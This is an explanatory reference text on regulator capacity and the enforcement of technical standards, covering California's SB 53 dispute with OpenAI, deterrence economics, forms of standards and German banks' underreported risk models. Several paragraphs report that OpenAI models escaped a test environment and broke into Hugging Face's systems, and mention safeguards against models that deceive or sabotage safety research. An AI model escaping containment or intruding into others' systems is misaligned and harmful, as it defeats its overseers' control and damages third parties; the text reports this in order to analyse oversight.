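# Regulator Capacity and the Enforcement of Technical Standards

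## What it takes to enforce a technical standard

Regulator capacity is the staff, money, expertise, tools and access to information that a regulator can use to check whether firms comply with the rules. Most of the evidence comes from banks, which American state governments began examining in the early 1800s. Firms usually know more about their own products than any official does, in banking as well as in aviation, offshore drilling, pollution control, medical devices and, more recently, artificial intelligence. A standard binds a firm only as far as someone outside the firm can tell whether it has been met.

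A dispute in California in February 2026 shows the difficulty of enforcing a technical standard. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, which it treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the document that matches safeguards to levels of risk. A state law known as SB 53, in force since January, requires large AI developers to publish such a framework and follow it. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not followed its own. The framework called for special safeguards against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety research, and the group saw no sign that OpenAI had put them in place before the release. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods, and that this model lacked it. Yet the company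 also acknowledged, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, that it had no definitive way to assess long-range autonomy. It relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, enforces SB 53. His office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating OpenAI. In an investigation, whether OpenAI broke the law would have depended on a property of the model that OpenAI itself could not measure directly. Bonta's office is still assembling the staff who might try to measure it. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that the office plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

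### Standards, regulators, supervision and capacity

A technical standard specifies in writing the requirements that a product, process or measurement must meet. Firms may follow it voluntarily, or the law may require them to. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework began as a voluntary standard. California's SB 53 made such frameworks binding on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, but let each company write its own.

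A regulator is a public body with the legal power to require compliance and penalise non-compliance. Bonta's office is a regulator in this sense, although it enforces all kinds of state law and AI is a small part of its work. AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, are usually not regulators because they cannot enforce rules.

Supervision is closer and more continuous than ordinary law enforcement. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, defines it as a system in which officials can gather non-public information from a firm outside the normal investigatory process and have discretion over what to do with it. A supervisor can read internal risk assessments, sit in on meetings and question employees without first suspecting a breach. The model comes from banking. Tarullo, in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*,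 stresses that bank supervisors also press banks to give up risky practices that no rule forbids. Almost everyone blamed the supervisors when Silicon Valley Bank and two other American banks failed in 2023, even though all three had mostly complied with the applicable regulations in the preceding years.

Relative capacity measures an overseer's staff, money, expertise, tools and access against the number, size and complexity of the things it must check. This is more useful than an absolute figure because ten examiners may be plenty for five small banks but far too few for one global bank. An overseer needs these resources because of information asymmetry, meaning that firms know more than the overseer does about their own compliance.

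### From the text to the penalty

To enforce a technical standard, officials must interpret it, obtain information, test the firm's claim, judge the result and act on it. Failure at any one of these five steps can leave the standard without effect.

Enforcers must first interpret a standard, because its text rarely fits the case exactly. OpenAI called the wording of its own framework "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the organisation Encode, read the relevant documents and found no ambiguity. By September 2026 the dispute was about which document applied. *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian report in Capital that draws on Fortune, describes a new allegation by the Midas Project. In May OpenAI had published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework,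 under which each new model should receive a risk level from one to three in four categories, one of them loss of control. The Midas Project found no such levels for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had assessed both under the Preparedness Framework instead, and it maintains that it complies with the law. An official has to settle which document applies and what it requires before anyone can know what to test for.

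Developers must provide some information without being asked. The law firm O'Melveny notes that they must publish a transparency report whenever they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model, and that large developers must also report regularly to California's Office of Emergency Services on catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Officials have to ask for anything further. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena later that month. The California Department of Justice, in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), described the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at the company. On 16 November he sued. His office said it still did not know the full scope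 of the problem because OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). In the complaint, which The Vanguard USA quotes via CyberScoop in *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, Bonta dismisses the company's response to his subpoenas as largely public material, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI disputes this. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press, in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the company had published detailed reports and engaged constructively with the office. No court has yet tested the allegations. By the state's account, though, OpenAI had still not answered its questions about six weeks after the subpoena, despite the state's legal power to demand answers.

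Testing means finding out whether the firm's claim is true. For AI models the usual instrument is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, gives an idea of the work. The company used three evaluations of cyber capability and listed the weaknesses of each:

- Capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a prepared target, cover only isolated skills and attack paths that somebody scripted in advance.
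- CVE-Bench, a public benchmark, covers only web applications, and OpenAI ran 34 of its 40 challenges because of technical trouble.
- The Cyber Range, a simulated network that OpenAI built itself, has no defenders who might notice and disrupt an attack.

An outside expert with suitable access to the model could repeat CVE-Bench, but to repeat the Cyber Range they would need OpenAI's cooperation or would have to build something similar. A regulator without such experts can delegate checks to the firm or its employees, or use a third-party audit. Bank supervisors face the same problem when they approve a bank's internal model, a statistical model whose estimates help set the bank's capital requirement.

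Officials still have to interpret test results. GPT-5.3-Codex passed OpenAI's thresholds on all three cyber evaluations. OpenAI wrote that it could not be certain the model had High capability but could not rule this out, so it applied the cyber safeguards. The proxy tests for autonomy were negative, and OpenAI concluded that it did not have to add further safeguards. The two decisions are compatible, since the evidence pointed in opposite directions. But a negative result is only as reliable as the proxy, and the Midas Project argued that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. An official would have to decide how much doubt the standard allows and whether that doubt counts for or against the developer. Regulators in other fields sometimes have an easier task. Tarullo points out that the US Environmental Protection Agency can measure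 what comes out of a plant, whereas nobody can directly observe a bank's risk of failure.

Finally, the regulator has to act, and what it does depends on the tools it has. Under the National Banking Act of 1863, federal examiners could close a bank that breached the statute, but had few other legal powers. Closing a bank over a modest breach could cut off a town's credit, so examiners often left the bank open. Tarullo recounts how Congress later added milder remedies, including cease-and-desist orders in 1966 and broader civil fines in 1978. Wills describes a similar range of escalating responses for AI, from informal guidance through delayed launches to the loss of a licence in extreme cases.

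### Capacity, authority, independence and willingness

Enforcement can be weak because a regulator lacks legal authority, meaning the power to demand information and impose consequences, though people often blame a shortage of staff. The Hugging Face attack fell outside the disclosure and enforcement rules of SB 53, according to Politico reporting cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. More engineers in Bonta's office would not have closed that gap in authority. He sued instead under the state's laws on public nuisance and unfair business practices.

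A regulator is independent if it can reach its own conclusions without direction from the firms it oversees or from politicians with a stake in the outcome. It can lose that independence through regulatory capture, in which it systematically favours the firms' interests over the public's. A regulator is willing if it is ready to use its powers and findings. Even a regulator that has not been captured can be unwilling, for example because it fears losing in court or sincerely believes that intervention does more harm than the breach.

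These qualities affect one another. Leaders who want lighter supervision can cut the staff who carry it out, and Tarullo cites an October 2025 press report that the Federal Reserve planned to cut its supervision staff by 30%. But one quality can change without the others. The weaknesses in supervision at the three failed banks lasted several years under agency heads appointed by both parties, and Tarullo concludes that supervision is prone to serious failures even under leaders who want it to be strong.

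Three imagined regulators, each facing OpenAI's claim about autonomy, illustrate the differences. The first is an institute with three hundred engineers and no legal powers. Its staff can study the framework and, if OpenAI gives them access to the model, may well devise better tests than the company's own. If OpenAI declines, they have nothing to test. If they find that the safeguards were required after all, they can publish the finding and hope that embarrassment leads the company to adopt them.

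Suppose a department has subpoena power, large fines and a staff of generalist lawyers. It obtains every document it asks for. It can punish a missing report or a missed deadline, because a lawyer can identify those from the documents. But it cannot tell a sound proxy evaluation from a poor one, so in practice it either accepts the firm's interpretation of the results or hires someone to provide another.

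A commission with the institute's engineers and the department's powers can run its own tests and conclude that OpenAI should have applied the safeguards, yet still take no action, perhaps because a minister intervened or because the commissioners thought the case too risky to bring. To the public and to other firms, this commission looks much the same as one that found nothing wrong. Extra staff would help the department a great deal but would hardly help the commission, and the institute needs a statute that gives it powers.

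### When a penalty deters

Most firms never face a full investigation, so enforcement works largely through what firms expect. The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, proposed that a person commits an offence when its expected utility exceeds that of the alternatives. He meant the model to cover white-collar and other violations as well as felonies. With Y for the gain from the offence, F for the penalty and p for the probability of paying it, the expected utility is p × U(Y − F) + (1 − p) × U(Y). For a firm that weighs only money and is indifferent to risk, utility is simply the sum of money, and the expression reduces to Y − p × F. Writing G for the gain from the breach, the firm complies when

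p × F ≥ G.

Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, state the same condition in reverse: a party commits the harmful act if and only if the gain exceeds the expected fine. The gain may be just the money saved by skipping a precaution. Becker's p is the probability of conviction, but p here is the detection probability, the chance that the regulator finds a given breach, so the condition assumes that the regulator penalises every breach it finds. A regulator that penalises only half of the breaches it finds halves the expected penalty, and for the commission with the file in the drawer the expected penalty is zero.

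In theory, a government could employ fewer inspectors by raising fines. If a firm cares only about the fine multiplied by the probability of detection, a tenfold rise in the fine makes up for a tenfold cut in that probability, and fines cost little to impose. Polinsky and Shavell show that under these assumptions the best fine is the largest the offender can pay. In practice, the law often sets a much lower ceiling. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 puts the maximum civil penalty at $1 million per violation. Even certain detection would not deter a developer from a single violation worth more than that to it, unless it also feared damage to its reputation. Becker shows that offenders who dislike risk respond more to a percentage rise in the penalty than to the same percentage rise in the probability of detection, and that the reverse holds for those who like risk.

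Where the penalty has a ceiling, deterrence depends on p, and it helps to break p into parts:

p = (k/N) × d.

N is the number of items that need review, k is the number the regulator reviews, and d is the chance that a review finds a breach when there is one. The split is this reference's own simplification. It assumes the regulator picks items at random, and it leaves out the diminishing returns to enforcement spending that Polinsky and Shavell include in their model.

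Suppose firms have 100 AI models on the market and the regulator reviews 20 of them a year, with a 50% chance of spotting a breach in any model it reviews. Then p, the chance of catching a given breach that year, is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1. With a penalty of €50 million, the expected penalty is €5 million, so a firm that gains €10 million from the breach will go ahead. The table shows what happens when the numbers change.

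| Situation | N | k | d | p | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.1 | €5m |
| Twice as many reviews | 100 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.2 | €10m |
| Reviews twice as likely to find a breach | 100 | 20 | 1.0 | 0.2 | €10m |
| Twice as many models on the market | 200 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.05 | €2.5m |
| More models, and breaches harder to find | 200 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.025 | €1.25m |

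Doubling either k or d only makes the firm indifferent. Doubling d also raises it to its maximum of 1.0, where no review misses a breach.

Money mainly raises k, because each review takes working days and a larger budget buys more of them. Expertise mainly raises d, because a reviewer who understands the product knows which results look wrong and what the firm has left out of the file. Money also pays for experts and good tools, and experienced reviewers work faster, but neither factor can fully replace the other. If reviewers catch only one breach in ten, a regulator that examines all 100 models still has a p of 0.1, the same as at the start.

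Industry growth raises N. Complexity lowers both d, because there are more places where a breach can go unnoticed, and k, because each review takes longer. In the last row of the table, the regulator would have to review 160 models instead of 20 to raise the expected penalty to €10 million. If a regulator's budget and skills stay the same while the industry expands, enforcement therefore weakens every year, even if nobody decides to weaken it.

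Polinsky and Shavell mention a finding by Lando and Shavell that an authority may do better to concentrate on a subset of potential offenders than to select at random from all of them, for instance by auditing only taxpayers whose surnames begin with certain letters. The imagined regulator can use its small staff in the same way. If it spreads its 20 reviews over all 100 models, it deters nobody who stands to gain €10 million. If it announces that it will draw all 20 from a particular group of 50, p within that group rises to 0.2 and the expected penalty to €10 million, which is just enough to deter, but the other 50 go unchecked. Where there are very few firms, as with frontier developers, a regulator might be able to review every important model. Then k equals N, and p reaches its maximum, d.

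## How the form of a standard changes the expertise needed to check it

An official who checks a valve needs different knowledge from one who checks a statistical model, even if both are trying to prevent the same accident. The way legislators and regulators write a standard therefore affects how much capacity it takes to enforce. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish three forms:

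- A prescriptive standard, which they call technology-based, specifies the equipment or steps that a firm must use.
- A performance-based standard limits the result, such as the amount of pollution, and leaves the means to the firm.
- A management-based standard requires the firm to study its own hazards and plan how to control them, and usually to carry out the plan.

Banking has a fourth form, the model-based standard, in which the firm's own calculation of its risk determines how strict a requirement it faces.

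### One leak, four rules

For each form of standard, the table gives an invented rule to protect people from a leak at a chemical plant that stores liquid ammonia, which is toxic.

| Form | Rule for the plant | What the inspector must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Fit a specified relief valve to every tank and test it once a year. | Recognise the valve and read the test record. |
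| Performance-based | Release no more than 50 kg of ammonia a year. | Measure releases, or tell whether the plant's own gauges are accurate. |
| Management-based | Identify every way ammonia could escape, write procedures to prevent it, and follow them. | Judge whether the analysis misses anything important and whether staff follow the procedures. |
| Model-based | Build a catch basin that can hold the largest spill the plant's approved model predicts. | Judge the model's data and assumptions, and notice when the plant changes them. |

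A prescriptive rule is easy to inspect because its drafters have already done the engineering. To require a particular valve, for example, they had to know that it suits every plant the rule covers. Coglianese and Lazer argue that this knowledge is realistic where firms run similar operations and their technology changes slowly. Where plants differ, the same rule may require a useless valve at one plant and leave the weak point of another unaddressed.

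A performance-based rule handles such differences better, provided that officials can measure the result at reasonable cost. They can do so for small, routine releases, but catastrophic leaks are so rare that the absence of one is weak evidence that a plant is safe. A plant with a 1% chance of a major leak each year has about a 90% chance of going ten years without one. A plant that is ten times safer has about a 99% chance, so an inspector can hardly distinguish the two after ten years without a major leak.

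American regulators turned to management-based rules for chemical accidents after the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India, where a leak from a Union Carbide plant killed more than 2,000 people. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration adopted a rule in 1992 that covered more than 25,000 sites, and the Environmental Protection Agency followed in 1996 with one that covered more than 15,000. Officials could not work out every possible failure at so many sites themselves, so both agencies left that work to the firms. Under the 1992 rule, a firm must analyse each hazardous process, write operating procedures for normal and emergency conditions, certify those procedures every year and audit its compliance every three years.

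Under such a rule, what officials have to check depends on the firm's own interests. Some plans pay for themselves, for instance because the firm finds that it can buy fewer chemicals. Officials then need only make sure that the firm plans seriously. Massachusetts relies on this in its toxic chemicals law, which requires firms to plan reductions but not to carry them out. In one survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. Where safety measures cost the firm more than they save, it has reason to leave hazards that are expensive to fix out of the plan, or to write a good plan and ignore it. Officials must then check both the plan and whether the firm follows it. The engineers most likely to discover a hidden leak path work for the firm and are well placed to conceal it from officials.

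Meat inspection shows how hard it is to check a plan. In the late 1990s the US Department of Agriculture began to require meat and poultry plants to analyse their contamination hazards and control them at critical points. Its inspectors already worked in every plant, examining carcasses by sight and smell. They could see whether a plant followed its plan but, according to a congressional audit that Coglianese and Lazer discuss, they didn't know enough about microbes to judge whether the plan was adequate. Officials at the two largest inspection offices estimated that reviewing every plan in their areas would take up to five more years. When the department examined 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44 of them, and 42 of those 44 had an incomplete hazard analysis. In terms of the detection formula, the department did many reviews, but each had a low chance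 of finding this kind of breach.

The new rules may still have done some good. The prevalence of *Salmonella* fell by roughly 10% to 60%, depending on the product. These before-and-after figures do not control for other causes, and the department had also introduced tests for bacteria, so the decline cannot be attributed to the plans alone. But requiring a firm to write a plan can change what it does even when the inspector cannot judge the plan's quality.

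A regulator with more money can review plans earlier. Canada required fish processors to get a plan approved before using it, whereas the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which Coglianese and Lazer describe as "resource-starved", reviewed plans only during inspections. The FDA visited each processor once a year and examined a single product line. About half the time that line was not running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork.

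Model-based rules take still more expertise to check. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) notes that many banks have more than 100 risk models with thousands of parameters, which the bank must keep recalibrating and the supervisor must keep monitoring. The ammonia plant might have only one model, but every assumption that shrinks the predicted spill also shrinks the basin the firm has to pay for. An inspector who finds a low estimate must work out whether the engineers had good reasons for it or chose it to make the basin cheaper.

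### When a coarse rule beats a finer one

Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *A Reason for Quantity Regulation*, explain why a government might sensibly ban a harmful activity rather than tax it. Economists usually prefer a tax because it lets the most valuable uses continue, but a ban can be easier to check. Suppose a government wants to reduce liquor sales on Sundays. If it taxes them, shops can record Sunday sales as Saturday sales, and an inspector has to go through the accounts to catch them. If it bans them, the inspector only has to drive past the shop to see whether it is open.

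Invented numbers can illustrate their model. Half the firms in an industry gain 12 from operating and the other half gain 2, while each firm that operates does harm of 8. A tax of 8 would ideally keep the first group in business and drive out the second, for an average net benefit of 2 per firm across the industry. An enforced ban closes every firm and brings the net benefit to 0. With no enforcement, every firm operates, and the average gain of 7 minus the harm of 8 gives a net benefit of −1 per firm.

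The enforcer spends 4 to prove any breach in court. It can see without searching that a firm is defying a ban, but finding an unpaid tax costs another 8. Firms know that an enforcer will not pursue a breach if it gains less from a conviction than the conviction costs. The table shows the average net benefit per firm.

| Enforcer's gain from a conviction | Ban | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | −1 | −1 |
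| Between 4 and 12 | 0 | −1 |
| Above 12 | 0 | 2 |

If A is the enforcer's gain, c is the cost of proof and s is the cost of the search, the ban does better than the tax when c < A < c + s. The tax is the better rule in theory and for a strong enforcer, but a weak enforcer gets more from the ban.

The argument depends on three premises. First, a breach of the coarse rule must be much easier to find. This is most plausible where neighbours and competitors can see it and complain, as they do about breaches of zoning rules. Second, the government must be unable to make the tax work just by raising the enforcer's reward. Glaeser and Shleifer warn that higher rewards encourage enforcers to bring bad cases and lead to more false convictions. Third, the industry must do more harm than good when nobody controls it. If the harm per firm is 6 instead of 8, an uncontrolled industry yields an average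 net benefit of 1 per firm, and the enforced ban is worse than a tax that nobody collects.

Haldane and Madouros (2012), in *The dog and the frisbee*, go further than Glaeser and Shleifer, for whom the finer rule would be better if someone could enforce it. Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, told a conference of central bankers at Jackson Hole that complex regulation might be worse at controlling crises as well as costly, and that in financial regulation "less may be more". The title refers to a dog's ability to catch a frisbee with a simple rule of thumb, even though the physics of its flight is complicated. Haldane and Madouros argued that people also make many decisions well in this way, and complained that regulators had answered the 2008 financial crisis with the same kind of thinking that had led to it.

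This holds only if the extra detail in a rule adds more error than accuracy. That is plausible for financial crises, which are rare and so provide little data. It is less plausible for the relief valves on ammonia tanks, since engineers can draw on thousands of test results.

The main objection to coarse rules is that firms move the risk to places the rules do not cover. If a regulator limits each ammonia tank to ten tonnes, a plant can comply by replacing one large tank with a dozen small ones, and the extra pipes and joints may leak more often than the old tank did. Glaeser and Shleifer themselves mention that when Mexico restricted its banks' borrowing from abroad, the banks kept borrowing through elaborate swap contracts with Western firms. They answer that a sophisticated scheme may work even worse where enforcement is poor.

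Banks had a similar opportunity before supervisors accepted their models. As Behn and colleagues describe, the earlier rules sorted assets into broad categories, each with a flat capital charge. A bank could replace a safe loan with a riskier one from the same category without holding more capital. Regulators adopted models partly to end such distortions, but the new standard was much harder to check.

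### A simple rule under a complex one

A regulator can also use both kinds of rule, with the simple one as a floor. At the ammonia plant, the required basin would then be the larger of two volumes:

required volume = max(model's prediction, half the largest tank).

Suppose the largest tank holds 100 cubic metres and an unbiased estimate of the spill is 70, so the plant must build a basin of 70 cubic metres. If its engineers understate the spill as 30, they can reduce the basin by only 20 cubic metres, because the floor is 50, half the tank's capacity. An inspector who knows nothing about the model can still check the floor by measuring the tank and the basin. The Basel rules for banks now contain a floor of this kind, and the meat inspectors' bacterial tests set a comparable minimum for meat plants that wrote their own plans.

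The floor limits the damage from a bad model but does not remove the incentive to game the rule. A plant that honestly predicts 30 cubic metres must still build 50, so it saves no money by making its tanks safer and does not have to build more if the prediction rises to 45. It can also lower the floor by splitting its largest tank. Officials still need to understand the model whenever its prediction is above the floor, but their mistakes do less damage.

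A minimum standard also needs a legal basis. In 2001 a US appeals court held that the Department of Agriculture's *Salmonella* standard exceeded its powers, because the test partly measured contamination already on the meat when it reached the plant.

### Starting with principles

The form of a standard also matters for frontier AI, because nobody yet knows which precautions work best. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung et al., 2024) compares specific rules with broad principles. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, while an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed is a principle. For AI, a rule might require developers to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release, while a principle might require only that the model be safe and secure.

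One proposal for AI regulation is that policymakers start mainly with principles, have regulators and independent third parties closely monitor how developers apply them, and urgently build up regulators' capacity. Requirements would become more specific as good practice emerges and officials learn. If experts understand the risks poorly and safety methods are immature, a detailed rule may oblige developers to do the wrong thing and keep doing it after something better appears. Developers are best placed to find better methods because they employ many of the leading safety researchers and have full access to their own models. But their commercial incentives do not match the public interest, so the proposal combines flexible wording with close oversight.

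Officials need the most judgement under principles, and they would have to exercise it when they have the least experience. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that principles usually cost more to enforce and that compliance with them is harder to verify. The case for simple rules does not solve this problem, because a short standard can still be hard to apply. A ban on Sunday liquor sales is short and precise, so a passer-by can spot a breach. "Safe and secure" is also short, but an official needs a great deal of expertise to apply it.

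Judging a safety practice is probably much easier than specifying one. A developer could submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its system is safe enough, and officials could look for flaws with help from outside experts. But even this easier task may be too hard for the staff a regulator has. The Department of Agriculture could hardly have written a separate hazard plan for every meat plant in the country, and its inspectors could not judge the plants' own plans either. If officials cannot judge a safety case, the developer's interpretation of the standard stands by default, much as it does when a developer writes its own safety framework and nobody outside can test its claims.

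American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction, from specific requirements for power plants to a more principle-based approach, which officials adopted from the 1990s after decades of experience. Schuett and colleagues point out that nuclear regulators initially knew more than the industry because the US military had developed the technology, and that this is certainly not true of AI. AI regulators might therefore be unable to start with detailed rules. The nuclear case also offers no example of inexperienced officials applying broad principles well.

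Policymakers could instead begin with a coarse limit, such as a cap on the computing power that a developer may use to train a model. Schuett and colleagues mention this option but prefer principles for now, because they doubt that premature rules could make the risks acceptable without blocking beneficial uses. On Glaeser and Shleifer's reasoning, a cap could be justified even if it blocks some beneficial uses, provided that officials can detect breaches cheaply and that uncontrolled development would do more harm than good. People who disagree about how dangerous frontier AI is will therefore disagree about the cap, even if they share a low opinion of the regulator.

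Some requirements can be specific from the start. Schuett and colleagues think policymakers can already list the categories of information developers must report about their models. Even a regulator without engineers could enforce such a list.

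## Bank supervisors and the banks' own risk models

When a bank uses its own model to work out how much capital it needs, its supervisor has to judge thousands of predictions about borrowers it has never met. Researchers can later compare those predictions with what happened, which is rarely possible for a chemical plant's accident plan. The evidence suggests that many banks' predictions erred in the banks' favour, and that their supervisors did not correct them for years.

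### From fixed weights to modelled ones

A bank funds its loans partly with borrowed money, such as deposits, and partly with capital, which is mostly its shareholders' money. Shareholders bear losses first, so capital protects depositors and gives the owners a reason to be careful. Banks left to themselves tend to hold too little capital, because deposit insurance and the prospect of a government rescue shift part of any loss onto others.

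In 1988 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international body that proposes rules for banks, agreed a common minimum called Basel I. For a single loan the rule amounts to

required capital = 8% × risk weight × size of the loan.

The bank looked up the risk weight in a short list: 0% for cash, 20% for claims on banks in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, 50% for home mortgages and 100% for loans to companies. A company loan of €100 million therefore needed €8 million of capital, whether the company was thriving or close to bankruptcy. A supervisor could check the weight by finding out what kind of borrower had taken the loan.

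Basel II, which the Committee published in 2004, let banks either stay with a standard approach, which kept a fixed weight of 100% for most company loans, or apply to use internal models. A bank with an approved model estimates the probability that a borrower will default within the next year, and a formula written by the Committee turns that estimate into a risk weight. If the weight is 60%, the same €100 million loan needs only €4.8 million of capital. The bank can use the other €3.2 million to support more lending or pay it out to shareholders.

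The formula is steepest for the safest borrowers, so small differences in their estimated default probability change the risk weight considerably. For a large company, the weight is about 65% at a default probability of 0.38% and 76% at 0.54%. Banks using the "foundation" version of the approach estimate only this probability, while those using the "advanced" version also estimate how much the borrower would owe at default and how much of that the bank would lose.

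Supervisors had to approve each model before a bank could use it to set capital. In Germany the bank had to show that it had already used the model internally for at least three years. Once supervisors approved a model, every loan in the portfolio it covered moved permanently to the new system. Only 45 of the 1,603 German banks that Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied applied, but those 45 made about half of the loans. Supervisors could not examine all their models at once and mostly took them in the order the applications arrived, so for several years the same bank had some portfolios under approved models and others still waiting for approval.

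### Two estimates for the same firm

Behn and colleagues used this delay to test whether banks changed their estimates when capital depended on them. Their data covered 2008 to 2012 and came from the German central bank's credit register, which records loans of at least €1.5 million.

Suppose a machine-tool company borrows from two banks, and the supervisor has approved the model for the loan's portfolio at only one of them. A lower estimate of the company's default probability reduces required capital at that bank but has no effect on capital at the other, where the portfolio is still awaiting approval. Both banks are estimating the same probability, because German loan contracts usually provide that a default on one loan counts as a default on all of them. Any systematic gap between the two estimates is therefore hard to attribute to the company.

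Banks' estimates of default probability for the same firm in the same year were 22% to 29% lower when the bank's capital requirement depended on them, after allowing for differences between the banks. At the median default probability of 0.38%, correcting an underestimate of that size would raise the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

The estimates were also lower than the actual default rates. Loans under approved models had an average reported default probability of 1.8%, but 2.6% of them defaulted. At the same banks, loans still under the standard approach had an average reported probability of 2.6% and a default rate of 2.2%. The recession of 2008 and 2009 therefore cannot easily explain the gap, because the banks' estimates were not too low for loans where they did not affect capital requirements.

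The errors were proportionally largest for the loans that looked safest. The table divides the loans under approved models into four groups, each with the same number of loans. The last two columns show the capital required for each €100 of unsecured lending, first using the banks' estimates and then using the default rates that followed.

| Reported default probability | Actual defaults as a multiple of reported | Capital using the estimates | Capital using actual defaults |
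|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Almost 10 | €1.9 | €6.1 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.9 | €7.8 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.7 | €9.4 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.5 | €14.3 |

Using the actual default rates for all the unsecured lending in these groups would have raised required capital by €34.7 billion, or 76%. About €24.4 billion of that would have come from the first group. Behn and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The result is much larger than the 12.5% to 17.5% increase because the calculation compares the estimates with actual defaults instead of with other banks' estimates, and because it includes the safest-looking loans, where the errors were worst and required capital rises fastest with the default rate.

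The regulation was supposed to lower capital requirements a little, to compensate banks for the cost of building models. Applying the formula to the estimates for loans still under the standard approach would have lowered their average risk weight from 61.6% to 59.0%. Loans under approved models had an average risk weight of 49.0%, although their losses were at least as high as those on loans under the standard approach.

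These numbers come from a 2021 working paper. Behn and colleagues published the study in the *Journal of Finance* in 2022 with the same main conclusions, that banks systematically under-reported risk and did so most where they had the most to gain.

### Did the banks know?

The best evidence that the banks' low risk estimates were not honest mistakes is the interest they charged. A bank that believed a borrower was safer would normally charge it less, but loans under approved models carried an average rate of 8.8%, against 7.9% for the others. The rate was still higher when Behn and colleagues compared loans to the same firm in the same year. However, the credit register does not contain interest rates, so the researchers had to infer them from repayment patterns and company accounts, and could do so for only 11,759 of the roughly 297,000 yearly loan records.

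An honest bank could also end up with low estimates through the so-called winner's curse. If three banks assess the same company with equally good but imperfect models, the most optimistic one offers the best terms and wins the loan. The register records only that bank's estimate, so the recorded estimates will be too low on average. This would explain why the problem was worse for new loans. Banks underestimated defaults on loans made in the year after the reform by more than on loans made in the year before, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and about one point in 2010. But the most optimistic bank should also have charged less interest, and the rates were higher.

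Rigid rules are another possible explanation. A loan officer could override the model's estimate, but if staff did so too often, the supervisor might ask the bank to revise the model. The bank could, however, freely change interest rates as it learned more about a borrower. It might therefore have charged a higher rate on a loan it knew was risky while its approved model still produced a low risk estimate. This could have happened without anyone intending to deceive the supervisor, but the supervisor would still have had worse information than the bank.

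The pattern of errors is harder to explain without incentives. For the same firm in the same year, banks with less capital to spare reported lower default probabilities than banks with more, as did banks that depended more heavily on lending for their income. The comparison by size does not support this explanation, since larger banks under-reported less, but Behn and colleagues had no firm expectation about size. They conclude that banks "optimised" the rules, but they do not accuse the banks of outright fraud.

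Banks probably lowered their risk estimates in a way that was also hard to detect. They needed permission to change an approved model, but some of its inputs, such as the quality of a firm's management, were matters of judgement, and leaving out an unfavourable impression would lower the estimate. The bias appeared in new loans, which had no earlier estimates for comparison. Banks did not noticeably cut the estimates for existing customers when a portfolio moved to the new system, and supervisors could easily have spotted such a cut.

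The benefits went to the large banks that could afford to build models. Rules meant to make banks safer helped these banks grow with less capital behind their loans, and they increased their lending by about 9% relative to the banks that stayed with the standard approach. Some borrowers probably gained from this, and Behn and colleagues do not assess whether the reform did more good than harm overall.

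### Why supervisors missed it

The supervisors were at a disadvantage because they had to check hundreds of models at about the same time and assessed each one separately, whereas the researchers could pool the loans of 45 banks.

Pooling loan data across banks makes a biased risk model easier to detect. Suppose a bank has 1,000 loans and reports a default probability of 0.4%, when the true figure is 0.55%. The reported figure implies four defaults a year, and the true one implies five or six. Chance alone often moves the count by two in either direction, so a single year of data is almost no help in telling which figure is right. With 100,000 such loans, the two figures imply 400 and 550 defaults, and chance would usually move the count by only about 20. Defaults also cluster in recessions, which makes an error harder to recognise even with many loans. An expert looking at one bank's model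 may therefore have a low chance of finding a bias that is obvious in the combined data.

The supervisors also lacked the interest rates on individual loans. If banks had been required to report them, an examiner could have looked for borrowers that a bank rated as safe but charged as if they were risky, without having to understand the bank's model. Banks set rates for other reasons too, so this check would only have shown which ratings to examine more closely. Better access to information might have helped here as much as more staff.

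Supervisors might also have known about the low estimates and tolerated them to encourage lending, in which case the problem was unwillingness to enforce the rules. Behn and colleagues consider this unlikely, because senior central bankers later described the gaps between banks' risk weights as a flaw to correct. Their results cannot rule out regulatory capture, but they are equally consistent with supervisors being outmatched by the banks.

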